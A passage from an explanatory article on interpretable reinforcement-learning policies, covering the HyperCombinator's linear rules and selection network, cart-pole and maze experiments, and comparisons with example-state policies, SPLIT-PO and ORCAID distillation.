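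where right is positive. Accelerating the cart tips the pole the other way, so the tilt follows θ″ = 10θ − acceleration. Combining the two equations gives

s³ + (c₂ − c₃)s² + (c₁ − 10)s + 10c₃ = 0

The three roots multiply to −10c₃. In a stable loop they all have negative real parts, so their product is negative and c₃ must be positive. Adding the cart's position to the rule doesn't remove this condition. A cart that rolls to the right with an upright pole must first speed up to make the pole lean left, and can then brake underneath it. The LQR rule for the cart-pole is consistent with this, because its coefficients on cart speed and pole angle have the same sign.

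By this calculation, B0 could not hold the pole and cart still by itself, whatever its other coefficients are. The policy balances the pole anyway, so either the second rule corrects the drift or the drift is too slow to matter before the episode ends. The coefficients were easy to read, but a plausible interpretation of one of them was wrong because it left out the closed loop.

On Cheetah Run, the order in which the policy uses its rules is easier to understand than the rules themselves. HC8 applies one rule for several time steps, switches to the next and repeats the sequence with every stride. A chart of which rule is active at each step shows how the policy divides up the stride, which would be impossible with a network that almost never uses the same linear piece twice.

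### Four mazes

The maze experiments use a simulated four-legged robot that must walk to a given goal within 600 steps. The reward doesn't reflect progress toward the goal, so Wabartha and Pineau used the training method RIS, which also teaches the policy to head for imagined halfway points. They compared RIS's usual network with HyperCombinators of 8, 16 and 64 rules in four mazes shaped like the letters U, S, Π and ω.

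HC64 did well on all four mazes. HC16 solved the U and S mazes most of the time, and HC8 solved the U maze most of the time. Every version reached the goal with at least one of the ten seeds, so the shorter lists are not too simple for these mazes. But all the versions needed more training than the network and failed more often. Wabartha and Pineau also halved the data in each update to fit their computers' memory, which may have slowed the learning.

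In the U maze, the robot walks down one corridor, crosses over and walks up another. One HC8 policy alternated between rules 0 and 1 to walk straight and between rules 2 and 3 to turn. Rules 0 and 1 worked in both corridors because the robot turned its body before walking up the second. In one episode, the policy started with rules 2 and 3 because the robot was facing the wrong way, as a video showed.

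Such patterns don't always appear, and training can erase them. An HC64 policy for the U maze had a clear structure after half a million training steps, when it took 410 steps to reach the goal. After 2 million training steps it reached the goal in 252, but its choices of rule had become hard to follow. An HC16 policy for the Π maze showed no clear pattern at any stage. It reached the goal after 1.5 million training steps but no longer did after 2 million.

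### What stays unreadable

The HyperCombinator chooses its rule with a neural network that people can't read. On Cheetah Run, this network has three layers of 1,024 units and about 2.1 million parameters, roughly twice as many as the policy network it replaces. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that their policy is interpretable only once the reader knows which rule it has picked, and that this doesn't fully explain why the agent acted as it did.

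A coefficient gives the effect of a change in one reading only while the policy stays with the same rule. For example, even if the chosen rule has a coefficient of zero on the pole's angle, the angle may still affect the action, because the selection network also receives it and may switch to another rule when it changes.

The HyperCombinator limits the number of rules but not the number or shape of the regions where each rule applies, so counting rules can make a policy look simpler than it is. For example, Dong and colleagues' doubling task has only two actions, so a policy with two rules could be optimal, but its selection network would have to switch between them about 2 billion times along a line.

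### Making the choice readable too

Akrour and colleagues choose actions by comparing the current state with a few example states. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, select linear rules by testing inequalities, and Hellouin de Menibus (2025), in *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis, uses small decision trees. The tasks and training methods differ, so the results in this table can't rank the methods:

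| Work | What each piece outputs | How the policy chooses | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wabartha and Pineau | a linear rule | a large network | 8 or 64 | 0.81 or 0.85, against 0.87 for a network |
| Akrour and colleagues | a fixed action | distance to example states | 5 to 40 | with the most pieces, above PPO on 5 of 7 tasks and above TRPO on 2 |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | a linear rule | inequalities in several measurements | 2 on Mountain Car | same return as the original network on Mountain Car |
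| Hellouin de Menibus | a linear rule with few inputs | questions about one measurement each | as few as 1 to 3 | 130 to 285 on Lunar Lander, against 287 for a network |

In Akrour and colleagues' policy, each example state has an action and a weight that falls quickly as the current state moves away from that example. The policy multiplies each action by its weight, adds the results and divides by 1 plus the sum of the weights. If two examples have weights of 3 and 1 and actions of 1 and −0.5, the output is (3 − 0.5)/5 = 0.5. Far from every example, the weights and the action are all close to zero, so a reader can see that the policy has no example similar to the current state.

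Each example has to be a state that the agent has visited, so a person can look at a picture of it. In a policy for a one-legged hopper, one example corresponds to landing, another to pushing off and a third to turning the ankle before the next landing. When Akrour and colleagues let training adjust the examples freely, returns were often higher, but some examples showed the robot's limbs passing through each other, and nobody could relate those examples to the gait.

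Ten examples were enough for the hopper, the cheetah and the four-legged robot to walk, but the two-legged walker only learned to stand, even with 40. The trained hopper policy relied on three of its ten examples, and the cheetah policy on four. Policies that started training with so few never learned to walk, so the extra examples seem to have helped during training even though the finished policies hardly needed them. With the fewest examples, the policies did worse than both deep methods on all seven tasks.

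Hellouin de Menibus's method, SPLIT-PO, builds on the interpretable continuous control tree, in which each question compares one measurement with a threshold and each linear rule uses only a few inputs. The designer has to fix that tree's shape in advance. SPLIT-PO adds a gate to every question, and training can close the gate so that the policy skips the question and the branch it leads to. If only one rule is left, the tree is an ordinary linear policy. On the pole-balancing task Inverted Pendulum, the trees reached a return of 1,000, the same as a neural network.

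ORCAID copies a trained network instead of learning from rewards. It splits the states with slanted boundaries, fits a linear rule in each region, and then merges neighbouring regions whenever one rule fits both nearly as well. It also removes coefficients that make little difference. The copy for the continuous version of Mountain Car has two rules:

push = 0.8 × position + 0.4

push = 0.6 × position − 0.5 × speed − 0.9

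Three inequalities in position and speed determine which rule applies. ORCAID rescales both inputs to run from 0 to 1, so the first rule always pushes the car right with a force of at least 0.4, and the second always pushes it left with at least 0.3. The inequalities alone therefore set the direction of the push, which matters most in this task, while the coefficients only adjust its strength. In a HyperCombinator, the part of the policy that sets the direction would be hidden in the selection network.

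Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks, the largest of which was HalfCheetah. ORCAID's copies earned at least as much reward as those of three other methods on every task except HalfCheetah. There, a rule-learning program called Cubist did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Cubist's copies were larger than ORCAID's on every task.

The copies can also reveal weaknesses in the original network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of the rules, for example by applying a rule for leaning left to leaning right, and let the mirrored rules override the network. These changes raised the return in 61% of cases on Swimmer, by up to 4.2%, and in 14% of cases on HalfCheetah, by up to 2.9%.

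Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to score the copies' readability from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, and left a study with people for later. ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 on Mountain Car, against 2.1 for an ordinary decision tree. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the rules averaged 2.6, slightly below the trees' 2.8 and 3.0, and the language models were evenly split over which was easier to understand.
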